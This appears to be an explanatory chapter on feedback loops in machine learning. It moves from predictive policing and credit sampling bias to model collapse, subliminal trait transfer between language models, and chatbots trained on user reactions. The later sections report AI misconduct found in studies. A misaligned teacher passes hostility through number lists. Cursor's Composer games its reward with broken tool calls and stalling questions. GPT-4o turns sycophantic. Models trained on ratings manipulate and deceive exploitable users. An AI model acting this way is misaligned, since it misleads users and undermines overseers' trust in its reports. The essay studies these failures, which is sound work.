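The idea remains attractive because crime clusters in a small number of places. In *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, an overview for the US think tank R Street Institute, Snider (2026) says that patrolling these "hot spots" has some of the strongest evidence in criminology, while results for predictive software are more mixed.

British police forces have both adopted and abandoned predictive technology. Kent Police, the first in the country to test it, cancelled its PredPol contract in the late 2010s because it found it "challenging" to show that the program reduced crime. Avon and Somerset Police built at least 23 models, according to Wilding and Burgess in *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted*, a 2026 investigation by Liberty Investigates and WIRED. By June 2023 Bristol City Council had stopped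 using two of these models, which scored children's risk of sexual and criminal exploitation.

This happened because the force rebuilt the models on police data alone. It wanted to cover five council areas with one method but could not agree data sharing with all of them. Council staff then found that vulnerable children were missing from the lists. One complained that recent victims of sexual offences scored below people who had committed burglaries. The models now had little information about children whom the police had never met, even if a school or social worker was worried about them. Independent reviewers could not find the source code or the list of variables, so they could not test the models.

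Adoption continues elsewhere. *Police use of AI* (Cardoso, 2026), an article for the campaign group Liberty, cites a map of more than 70 AI tools that police use in England and Wales. The College of Policing, which sets standards for those forces, is examining about 100 tools and wants to spread the ones that work. Its page on a *Knife crime prediction model* in the West Midlands reports that the model is 38% more accurate than a traditional hot-spot approach. Accuracy here presumably means agreement with recorded knife crime, so the figure can't show whether the records are representative.

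*DHS Feeding Citizens’ Bank Records To Predictive Policing Units* (Cushing, 2026) relays a finding by the news site 404 Media that US Border Patrol units analyse people's financial activity and pass tips to local police, who then pull over drivers not suspected of any specific crime. Police can only find something on the drivers they stop, so records of successful searches would be another set of selective labels.

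Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that assess the risk that a person will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a criminal activity. Systems that predict an individual's offending on a broader basis are classified as high-risk and are subject to other requirements, including human oversight.

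According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* (2025), the ban does not cover software that predicts where crime will happen, unless police use a location's score to profile a person. Lum, Isaac and Ensign's group studied feedback loops in this kind of software. The guidelines are not binding, and according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, regulators had announced no enforcement of any of the Act's prohibitions by early 2026.

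### Collecting data the model would not choose

Institutions can try to make up for missing outcomes with assumptions. Lenders sometimes guess whether rejected applicants would have repaid their loans and train models on the guesses. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, 2024) found that this has only modest potential to improve credit models. Correcting the evaluation of the models was more useful, and raised profit by about 8% when the lender used it to decide what share of applicants to accept.

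Valdrighi and colleagues take a more cautious approach, giving each rejected applicant a range of plausible repayment probabilities and training the model against roughly the worst case in that range. In lending simulations, their method performed almost as well as retraining with every outcome known. The method's worst-case guarantee weakens as the bank rejects more people and the ranges widen. A range from 0 to 100% always contains the true probability but provides no information about the applicant.

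The more reliable remedy is to collect some of the missing data deliberately. A bank can approve a small random sample of the people its model would reject. If it approves 2% of them, it can count each of these borrowers fifty times in training, to also represent forty-nine applicants it rejected. Ensign and colleagues' correction applies the same principle by giving less weight to records from places that officers visit often.

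Suppose a bank lends £1,000 each to a sample of 200 people from a group it used to reject. It earns £100 on each loan repaid and loses £600 on each default. If 30% of them default, the bank loses £110 per loan on average, or £22,000 in total. In return, it learns the group's default rate to within about 6 percentage points either way. Halving that margin takes four times as many loans and costs £88,000. The experiment pays for itself only if the bank finds enough people in the group whose default rate is below 14%, the point at which lending to them becomes profitable. A default may also damage the borrower's credit record.

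There are cheaper ways to learn than random selection. *Hidden Tails* (2026) proposes ranking the missing outcomes by how much uncertainty each would remove about the model's worst losses, divided by the cost of finding out. A bank using this ranking would spend its budget where an answer could change a decision. It should still select some cases at random, because the ranking depends on assumptions about people the bank has never observed.

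In some settings, the harm from collecting additional data is unacceptable. Few courts would release a defendant they consider dangerous just to improve a dataset. Random searches impose on innocent people, and extra medical tests can harm patients. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, notes that high stakes make careful evaluation essential but also harder.

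Random patrols are easier to justify, and the Los Angeles trial showed that officers will follow maps without knowing how they were made. But ten square miles contain about 1,100 boxes of the size used in the trial, so a force that chose one of its twenty daily patrol boxes at random would visit each box this way only about once every three years. It would therefore have to pool the results from similar areas.

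Even then, data from random patrols would include only what officers notice and choose to record. Random patrols would remove the bias in where officers go, but not in whom they arrest. To correct for that, a force needs data from outside the police, such as a survey of victims. Lum and Isaac point out that the existing American survey gives national estimates, so it is of little help in judging a single city's records.

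## What happens when models are trained on the output of other models?

A police force that distrusts its own records can look for outside data, such as a survey. Developers of large language models, which learn to write by predicting the next word of existing text, have long used the web as their outside source. People wrote nearly all the text on the web until late 2022, but models now write a growing share, and later models learn from this mix of human and model writing.

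### How much of the web is AI-written

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a study for the Pew Research Center, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 490,000 English-language web pages through Open Pangram, a program that estimates from patterns of wording whether AI wrote or substantially edited a text. The pages came from Common Crawl, an archive that copies much of the public web about once a month. In the July 2026 sample of 10,000 pages, 10% showed significant signs of AI authorship. Many pages in the sample are older than ChatGPT. Among those dated after its release in November 2022, the share was 35%.

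In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal and colleagues (2026) used a different archive and also found 35% for websites newly published by mid-2025. The match is partly luck, since the two figures cover different periods and kinds of page. The Pew Research Center also warns in its methodology that only 10–15% of pages carry a date, and that these pages are not a random subset of the web.

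AI-text detectors err in both directions. Open Pangram misses some AI text, and it flags about 1% of pages from 2021 and 2022, when there was hardly any AI text. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of human pages, caught only half of the AI pages, and flagged 10% of pages overall, the true share of AI pages would be about 18%.

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) corrected for both kinds of error. They combined two detectors, measured how often each fails on different kinds of page, and applied them to 5.1 million pages in many languages. They estimated that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. This is higher than Pew's 10%, probably partly because they corrected for missed AI text and partly because they left out very short pages. Language can't explain the gap, because they found AI text to be more common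 in English than in other languages.

The share of web pages containing AI text has risen by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 points a year in the two years before. Most of the growth is on sites that few others link to, such as those of small businesses. AI text appears on 27.5% of pages in the least-linked group of sites and 11.6% in the most-linked group. A developer who favours well-linked sites when choosing training text will presumably collect less AI text.

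Model output also reaches training data by routes other than the web. In distillation, developers deliberately train a "student" model to imitate the output of a "teacher" model, often to get a smaller and cheaper version. Training data produced by a model is called synthetic data, whether or not developers included it on purpose.

### Refitting a bell curve to its own samples

Model collapse is easiest to see in a bell curve, which has only two parameters, its mean and its variance (a measure of spread). Suppose the true curve has mean 0 and variance 1. A statistician draws 100 measurements from it and fits a new curve by maximum likelihood, meaning they choose the curve under which those measurements are most probable. They then discard the measurements, draw 100 new ones from the fitted curve, and fit again.

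Maximum likelihood measures spread around the sample's own mean. The sample is always at least as close to that mean as to the true one, so the fitted variance is too small, averaging 99% of the true variance. The expected variance therefore falls by 1% each generation, to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37% of its original value, after 100 generations. A few runs with unusually high variance raise this average, and in a typical run only about 13% of the original variance is left.

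Rare values disappear first. In the original data, 4.6% of measurements lie more than 2 units from the centre. Once the variance has fallen to 37% of its original value, only about 0.1% lie that far from the new centre.

The mean also drifts. Each sample's average differs slightly from the mean by chance, and the next generation starts from that average. After 100 generations, the mean is typically about 0.8 away from its original value.

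Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when calculating the variance makes the estimate correct on average. But the variance still shrinks in most runs, and the mean now drifts without limit.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues brought the problem to wide attention with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They found that indiscriminate training on model output causes "irreversible defects", in which the rare parts of the original data disappear, and showed this in both language models and simpler models. In an experiment in the 2023 version of their work, they started from Wikipedia text and repeatedly trained a small language model on its own output. Its error on real text rose at first, then fell back and levelled off at 12.5–50% above that of the first model. Later generations also wrote sentences that the first model would never have produced.

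### Replacing data or adding to it

The bell-curve example throws away all earlier data in each round, but older data remains on the web after a model is trained. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) let synthetic data accumulate alongside the original data and found that the error stopped growing.

The same bell curve shows why. The table gives the typical distance between the fitted mean and the true mean when the variance is held at 1 and each round adds 100 new measurements.

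| Round | All data replaced | All replaced, but 10% of each new batch is real | Synthetic data added to all earlier data | Real data added to all earlier data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.13 or less | 0.03 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| In the long run | grows without limit | 0.23 | 0.13 | approaches 0 |

When data accumulates, each new batch is a smaller share of the total (half for the second, a third for the third), so each new chance error counts for less. The squared error is proportional to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds 1.65, even though real data falls to 1% of the total by round 100. The column with 10% real data follows the rule Hardt used for retraining, with real data as the stable signal and a feedback strength of 0.9.

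Accumulating data stops the error from growing, but the synthetic data adds no information about the true mean. After 100 rounds, the error is about 13 times what it would be with the same amount of real data. Whether this counts as collapse depends on the definition.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 research papers. Three define it by the model's error on real data, which must rise catastrophically, rise at all, or grow without limit, depending on the definition. Four define it by a change in what the model produces: its variety shrinks towards zero, whole categories vanish or blur together, rare cases vanish, or invented material appears. Under the remaining definition, a model has collapsed when additional data improves it less than it used to.

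Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same graph because they define collapse differently. In one experiment, an image generator was trained partly on its own pictures of faces, and its error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The experimenters called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser's group said the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising.

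### What is likely to disappear

Schaeffer and colleagues also consider how long collapse would take. In a simple example, a model only counts how often each word occurs, and each new model counts the words in a sample of the previous model's output. Eventually a single word remains, but the expected number of generations this takes grows with the size of the sample. Today's models are trained on trillions of words, so total collapse would take too many generations to be a practical concern.

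Rare words are much more likely to disappear. A word that occurs once in the sample has a 37% chance of being absent from the next sample of the same size, whatever that size is. After ten generations, about 84% of such words have disappeared. A word that occurs ten times will almost certainly survive the first generation.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that a catastrophic rise in error is unlikely, but that models will lose some rare material. They can't say how much or how fast, and note that the loss can affect minority groups most. Xie and Hu (2026) are more pessimistic in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, describing collapse as generally irreversible and reporting that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause it. Part of this disagreement is again about definitions, since studies that count any extra error as collapse will find it with little synthetic data.

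The optimistic view seems right about total failure, but it assumes that models train on all the data that has accumulated. In practice, a developer may use only a selection of that data, and human text may make up less of the selection each year. Schaeffer and colleagues report that error appears to level off in this case too, but nobody had proved it when they wrote. They also note that leading companies already hold large collections of older human text. Those collections can preserve rare words but can't supply facts about events after 2022.

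Many systems favour the most probable words when generating text. Xie and Hu point out that this removes rare expressions before the text reaches the next training set. They suggest watching for warning signs such as fewer distinct phrases and worse performance on rare subjects. Dolezal and colleagues found evidence that AI text makes the web less varied in meaning and more positive in tone, but no significant evidence that it reduces factual accuracy.

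### Checking synthetic data

Developers usually filter model output before training on it, using human reviewers or another model. The filtering adds information that the original model lacked.

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests how far filtering can help. The researchers trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, had it produce new ones, kept only those an outside verifier accepted, and retrained it on them. After 40 rounds, the generator's digits looked about as good as those of a model trained on 60,000 real images. Without the verifier, quality and variety collapsed.

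Yi and colleagues also prove, for a simple statistical model, that repeated filtering eventually pulls the trained model towards the verifier's assumptions about the data. Suppose the verifier's estimate of the average is off by 0.3. A model that starts with an error of 1 will improve until its error is about 0.3, while one that starts with an error of 0.1 will get worse. Stricter filtering changes how fast this happens but not the final error. A team that watches only the first few rounds could therefore mistake a temporary gain for a lasting one.

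The web also contains output from many different models. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent models and their data sources as a network, with an arrow from each source to each model that learns from it. A stable source is one that doesn't change, such as human data or a model that nobody retrains. They define collapse as error far above what the same amount of natural data would give. In their theory, a model avoids collapse exactly when every model that feeds into it has data that traces back to a stable source.

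A model can collapse even if it has a stable source of its own. In one example, a model learns from a stable source and from a second model that trains only on its own output. The second model collapses and causes the first to collapse too. But a student trained entirely on synthetic data can do well if its teacher is stable.

The theory assumes that all the models are trained to learn the same thing, and its detailed results cover standard statistical methods rather than commercial language models. It does suggest that developers need to know where their suppliers' data comes from, but few web pages include that information.

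### How much bias can build up

A feedback loop can skew a dataset in a specific way without lowering its overall quality. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) gives the example of a set of photos of female healthcare workers, two-thirds labelled "nurse" and one-third "doctor". If nothing in a photo reveals the job, a model that always picks the likelier label will label every new photo "nurse". Doubling the dataset with these machine-labelled photos raises the share of nurses from 67% to 83%. A model that instead picked "nurse" at random two-thirds of the time would keep the share at 67%, but it would label more individual photos wrongly.

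Taori and Hashimoto use this idea to limit how far bias can grow. Let δ be the most by which a newly trained model's bias can differ from the bias in its training data. If every round adds m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the current model, the total bias added by the model and the loop never exceeds

δ × (m + k)/m.

If models label 20% of new examples, the limit is 1.25 times δ, or 2.5 percentage points when δ is 2 points. If they label 80%, the limit is 5 times δ, or 10 points for the same δ. If 35% of new text came from models, as the studies of recent web pages suggest, the limit would be about 1.5 times δ.

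The formula is optimistic when applied to the web, because it assumes that human contributions keep their original distribution. It also gives a worst case, not a prediction. In the experiments, an image classifier stayed stable, while a system that describes people's activities in photos started with a large δ and quickly became more gender-biased. Language models became more toxic and repetitive, but much less so when they chose words at random according to their probabilities than when they searched for the most likely text.

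### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Someone who examined enough of the training data could in principle find the problems described so far, for example by counting nurses. Such checks can miss what Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) call subliminal learning in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

In one experiment, researchers told a teacher model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls, and asked it to continue lists of numbers. A filter removed any answer that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers. The researchers then fine-tuned (further trained) a student model on the remaining lists. The student was a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano without the instruction about owls. It named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Lists from a teacher with no such instruction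 had no comparable effect.

Harmful behaviour passed from teacher to student in the same way. Here the teacher was a version of GPT-4.1 that had become broadly misaligned, giving hostile or dangerous answers, after training on insecure code. The researchers removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the number lists it generated. Students trained on the remaining data gave misaligned answers to about 10% of neutral questions, roughly ten times the rate of the control groups. Students trained instead on the teacher's correct, harmless-looking solutions to school mathematics problems gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, against less than 1% for controls.

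The student acquired the teacher's trait only when both came from the same starting model or closely matched ones. Cloud and colleagues explain this mathematically. Let Δ be the small change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be the matrix that converts small parameter changes into changes in output on the training prompts. The student starts where the teacher started, so their outputs differ by about JΔ. If training minimises the squared difference, one small step changes the student's parameters by a multiple of JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and Δ is proportional to |JΔ|², which can't be negative. The student's parameters therefore move towards the teacher's, or at worst get no closer, whatever the prompts are about. This isn't guaranteed if the student has a different starting point.

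Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, tested whether a model's preferences can pass to another model through ordinary language. A teacher model with a preference for dolphins reworded sentences on unrelated subjects, and another model discarded any version that did not closely preserve the meaning. Student models trained on the remaining sentences chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The increase was still 18 points when the reworded sentences were insults about dolphins. The corresponding increases for eagles were 11 and 13 points. In the small model tested, the effect was weak for elephants and wolves and not statistically significant for owls.

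### Is it an artefact of the training method?

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) dispute how general the effect is. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original parameters unchanged. The add-on's "rank" determines how much it can learn. In experiments with openly available models, the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks, weaker at very low and very high ones, and absent when the researchers trained all the parameters.

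They suggest that a small add-on can reproduce the teacher's numbers most easily by adopting the preference that produced them. A model with more capacity may learn the number patterns directly.

The effect also depended on the system prompt, the instruction that precedes a conversation. In one test, a student model trained on numbers from a model that favored wolves mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when it had the same system prompt as in training. With no system prompt, it mentioned them in 13%, not far above the 9% for a model without this training.

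These findings don't contradict the mathematical argument, which gives the direction of a single small step but not its size, so the effect can be too small to notice. LoRA can't be the whole explanation, because Cloud and colleagues found something similar in a small network for recognising handwritten digits, which engineers would normally train in full. Still, the dispute matters most for the misalignment results, which come from OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI does not disclose the service's method, so nobody outside the company can check whether these results also depend on LoRA.

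Later work has confirmed that the effect occurs under LoRA and found that it can be harder to detect than the owl example suggests. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, trained students from five open models. In 75% of their tests, some other trait increased more in the student than the teacher's own trait did. For instance, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise a student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald. Testing only for the teacher's trait would therefore understate what the student had picked up.

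The evidence supports only the claim that a model can pass on a trait through data that does not mention it if the student starts from the same base model and the training method suits the transfer. These conditions are common enough to matter, since many developers use LoRA and companies often derive several versions from one base model. There is much less evidence about full training, or about traits more complex than a favourite animal. Xie and Hu also suggest studying whether traits persist over several generations, which would show whether this is a lasting feedback loop or a one-time transfer.

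### What reading the data can't reveal

Reading training data remains useful for finding errors, duplicates and open hostility. But a reviewer would find nothing objectionable in a list of numbers or a faithful paraphrase, and a filter based on meaning has the same limitation. A team that relied on reading might discover the fault only after users encountered it, delaying its correction. Cloud and colleagues recommend that safety evaluations also examine the origins of models and data. Gisler and colleagues suggest testing the teacher for unwanted traits before using its output.

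Testing a teacher model requires some idea of what to look for. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, propose a method that avoids this requirement. They take several datasets on different tasks from one teacher, fine-tune a separate copy of the same base model on each, and record how the parameters change. The skills learned should vary by task, while a hidden trait should appear in every copy to about the same degree.

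To find the direction that carries a hidden trait, developers can divide the average change in each direction by its variance across copies of the model. For example, suppose three copies move by 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 in the direction of the trait, and by 10, 4 and 4 in the direction of a skill. The average change is six times larger for the skill, but dividing by the variance gives a score of 150 for the trait and 0.75 for the skill. Developers can then exaggerate the high-scoring direction and see what the model starts to talk about. In the experiments, models began to mention the hidden favourite animal in answers to unrelated questions. Removing the direction suppressed the preference with almost no loss of performance.

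The method always returns some direction, even when there is no hidden trait, so people still have to interpret the result. It also needs several datasets from one known teacher. A company that distils its own models has these datasets, but one that collects text from the web usually can't tell which model wrote which page.

### When models learn from writing about AI

Some model behaviour may spread through text that describes it. The web contains news reports of chatbots that lied, research on how AI might deceive people, and novels about machines that turn on their makers. A language model trained on this text learns what an AI system is likely to do, and developers then train it to answer as an AI system. If reports of one model's misconduct make the next model more likely to misbehave, public discussion becomes part of a feedback loop.

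There is indirect evidence that training text can change a model's character in this way. One example is the model that became hostile after learning to write insecure code. *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, 2025) reports another, in which models trained on 19th-century names for birds sometimes answered as if they lived in that century. In both cases, a narrow set of examples changed behaviour on unrelated subjects, though neither experiment used writing about AI.

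Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea directly in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying how much the training text said about AI behaving well or badly. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI made misaligned answers more common, while adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training to make the models helpful weakened these effects but did not remove them.

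This is good evidence that writing about AI can influence a model. It is weaker evidence about the effect of ordinary journalism or research, because the researchers deliberately added large numbers of documents about AI, and the models were small by the standards of 2026. Developers can at least find this material by reading the training data, which would not reveal a preference hidden in numbers. Deleting it all would make a model less useful to people trying to prevent AI failures, because the model would never have read about them. Adding accounts of AI systems that behave well avoids that problem, and it made a large difference in the experiment.

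## What do models learn when users' reactions are the reward?

Developers also train language models on how people react to them. Someone using a chatbot may click a thumbs-up, send an annoyed follow-up message or never return, and a programmer may keep or delete the code an AI assistant wrote. Chatbot companies have traditionally relied on paid annotators, who compare answers according to written guidelines. Users' reactions cost less and come from the people the product is supposed to help. Training on them also creates a feedback loop, because each new version of the model writes the answers that people react to next.

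Reinforcement learning rewards a chatbot's answers much as Kuaishou's system rewards video recommendations. This can lead to reward hacking, where the score rises but the quality it was meant to measure does not improve.

### From a heart to a reward

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe how Meta turned users' reactions to its Meta AI chatbot into a reward. Users can attach a heart to an answer. The team chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active the following week. This correlation may arise because cheerful people both give more hearts and stay longer.

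Only about one answer in a thousand gets a heart. The team therefore collected a million answers, a tenth of them with hearts, and trained a second model to predict how likely an answer was to get one. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, these predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the real rate of hearts. The team then added the prediction to the chatbot's reward, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety based on annotators' judgements.

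The researchers trained three versions that differed only in the weight of the heart score, and tested each on at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight of the heart score | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The last column shows reward hacking. People often give a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, so answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. With the highest weight, the chatbot began ending conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye each time. Both retrained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and their safety scores fell. The model that predicted hearts gave low scores to some justified refusals and was poor at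 telling true answers from false ones.

The 28% increase is also small in absolute terms, at about 128 hearts per 100,000 answers instead of 100. The count doesn't measure what the other users thought.

Every step of turning users' reactions into a reward can go wrong. A company decides which reactions to record, which examples to keep, how to score them and how much weight the score gets. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat whatever raised the reward, including anything that raised it by mistake. Users can also exploit the process deliberately. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) shows that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users can make a model spread false information.

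### A new version every five hours

At Meta the weak point was the link between hearts and satisfaction. At Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, it was the treatment of failures. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explain how the company retrained its coding model, Composer, on live use in 2026. Each cycle has four steps:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from people's interactions with the current version.
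2. Software converts their responses into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all the model's parameters.
4. The new version goes through a set of coding tests, and Cursor deploys it if it has not become significantly worse.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, so the company can release several versions a day. The company works this quickly so that users' reactions come from the version in training, or one close to it, which lowers the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it still helps.

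In a live comparison, code written by the retrained Composer 1.5 stayed in users' projects 2.28% more often. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and waiting time fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, and the first two measures are probably close to the reward itself, so they are better evidence that training raised the reward than that the code improved.

Composer reads files and runs commands by writing "tool calls", which are instructions that the editor carries out. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. Composer then learned to write invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never receive a negative reward.

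A simplified example shows how this could happen. Suppose success earns +1 and failure −1, and the model succeeds at a certain task 30% of the time. Its average reward for trying is −0.4, so training makes trying less probable. Broken calls earn nothing, but the probabilities of all possible responses must add up to 1, so broken calls become more probable as real attempts become less probable. On a task with a 70% success rate, trying earns +0.4 on average and the model keeps trying. Leaving broken calls out of the training examples is enough to produce this pattern, even though it looks like a deliberate effort to avoid hard tasks. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. In this example, a broken call would then earn −1, which is worse than the average reward for any attempt with some chance of success.

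The second, subtler fault arose because part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, and Composer couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Cursor could not simply penalise questions, since asking is the right response to an ambiguous request. But the reward never began to discourage further questions, however many Composer asked, and without intervention the share of responses containing edits would have dropped steeply. Staff noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the share.

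Cursor does not explain how it found the broken calls or how long either fault lasted. When each loop takes five hours, a fault that takes a week to correct can persist through more than thirty versions.

Cursor and SpaceXAI have since jointly trained a larger model, Grok 4.5. SpaceX has acquired Cursor, according to IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026). The training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor, with real interactions between developers and agents. Training on such interactions doesn't necessarily mean using people's reactions as the reward.

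### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, so that it told people what they wanted to hear. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to the company's first statement on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

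The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changes that are harmless on their own can cause harm when combined. Suppose, for example, that an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 7 and 9. If user ratings make up 15% of the total reward, the honest answer scores higher, 7.55 to 7.3. At 30%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.6 to 7.1. Two changes that each add 15 percentage points to the weight of user ratings could therefore pass separate tests but together produce a model that flatters users.

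OpenAI tested the combined model as well. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But that trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of reaction that the new reward signal used, so it was unlikely to reveal that users were rewarding the wrong thing. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, so the company had to weigh the testers' unease against favourable numbers. It chose to launch the model and later called this "the wrong call".

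The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The full correction therefore came about five days after the release began. OpenAI didn't need to retrain anything because it still had a working earlier version.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. It has promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.

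Because several things changed at once, the episode can't show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up signal. Meta's experiment varied only the weight of the heart score, so it is clearer evidence that users' reactions can change a chatbot's personality. The most visible change was again a more cheerful tone.

### Singling out a few users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training could produce a model that behaves badly only with the people who reward it for doing so. Such a model would be harder to notice than one that flatters everyone.

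The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, and used other language models to simulate users, who rated each answer from 1 to 10. They treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on both, and repeated the process until ratings stopped rising. They built four settings in which honest answers could earn low ratings.

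| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as gambling | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking help | Good news, since they couldn't see that the booking had failed | To claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | Advice to go ahead, because the simulation made the experience pleasant | To leave out the risks |
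| Political questions | Agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

These behaviours emerged within a few rounds of training. But few people would reward a therapist for encouraging an addiction, so the researchers then made only some users in the therapy setting exploitable. The model saw a short profile of each user, which described exploitable users as gullible or dependent and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

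An example shows why such a small share is enough. Suppose exploitable users rate honest advice 6 and encouragement 9, while everyone else rates them 7 and 2. Giving everyone honest advice gets an average rating of 6.98, encouraging everyone gets 2.14, and encouraging only the exploitable 2% gets 7.04. Encouraging only the exploitable users gets the highest average however small the group is, as long as the model can recognise its members and encounters enough of them in training to learn the difference. A company watching average ratings would see a rise of 0.06 compared with giving everyone honest advice.

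The model could distinguish exploitable users without a description of their character. In another experiment, half the users were exploitable, and the only visible difference between the groups was their favourite colour. The model learned to treat people who liked red differently from people who liked blue, and did so faster than when the profiles mentioned gullibility. It made more mistakes when the opening messages were identical and only the conversation itself could reveal the difference. In that case, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of conversations with other users.

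Two remedies worked poorly. The first was to mix standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, harmful behaviour in the therapy setting barely fell, although the model scored better on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Those tests were already a weak guide to the harmful behaviour. A model trained with users of whom 2% were exploitable scored no worse on them than the original model, presumably because the test questions rarely contained the cues that triggered the behaviour.

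The second remedy was to have another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline examples that the filter let through. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to nudge people out of booking, which a user would find harder to recognise as deception. For instance, it questioned whether they wanted to travel in such weather.

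The experiments show that this kind of targeting can emerge, but not how often it would emerge in a real product, because the simulated booking tool always failed, the 2% share of exploitable users was an assumption, and the models were small by 2026 standards. However, Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful. If 2% of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in 2025 had been exploitable, that would have been 10 million people, and testers who try a few hundred typical conversations could easily miss them.

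Later evidence from real people supports parts of the argument. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) reports an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which advisers based on GPT-4o had a hidden objective. The odds that participants chose an inferior option rose five- to eightfold, yet they rated the advisers as helpful. This shows that ratings can fail to reveal manipulation, but not that training on ratings would create a hidden objective, because the researchers gave the models theirs directly. At Meta, hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where people may be especially open to influence, but the study didn't test for targeted harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that current training methods may reward models for manipulating users, and that there is limited evidence on how large the effects of growing manipulative abilities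 will be.

### Changing users instead of serving them

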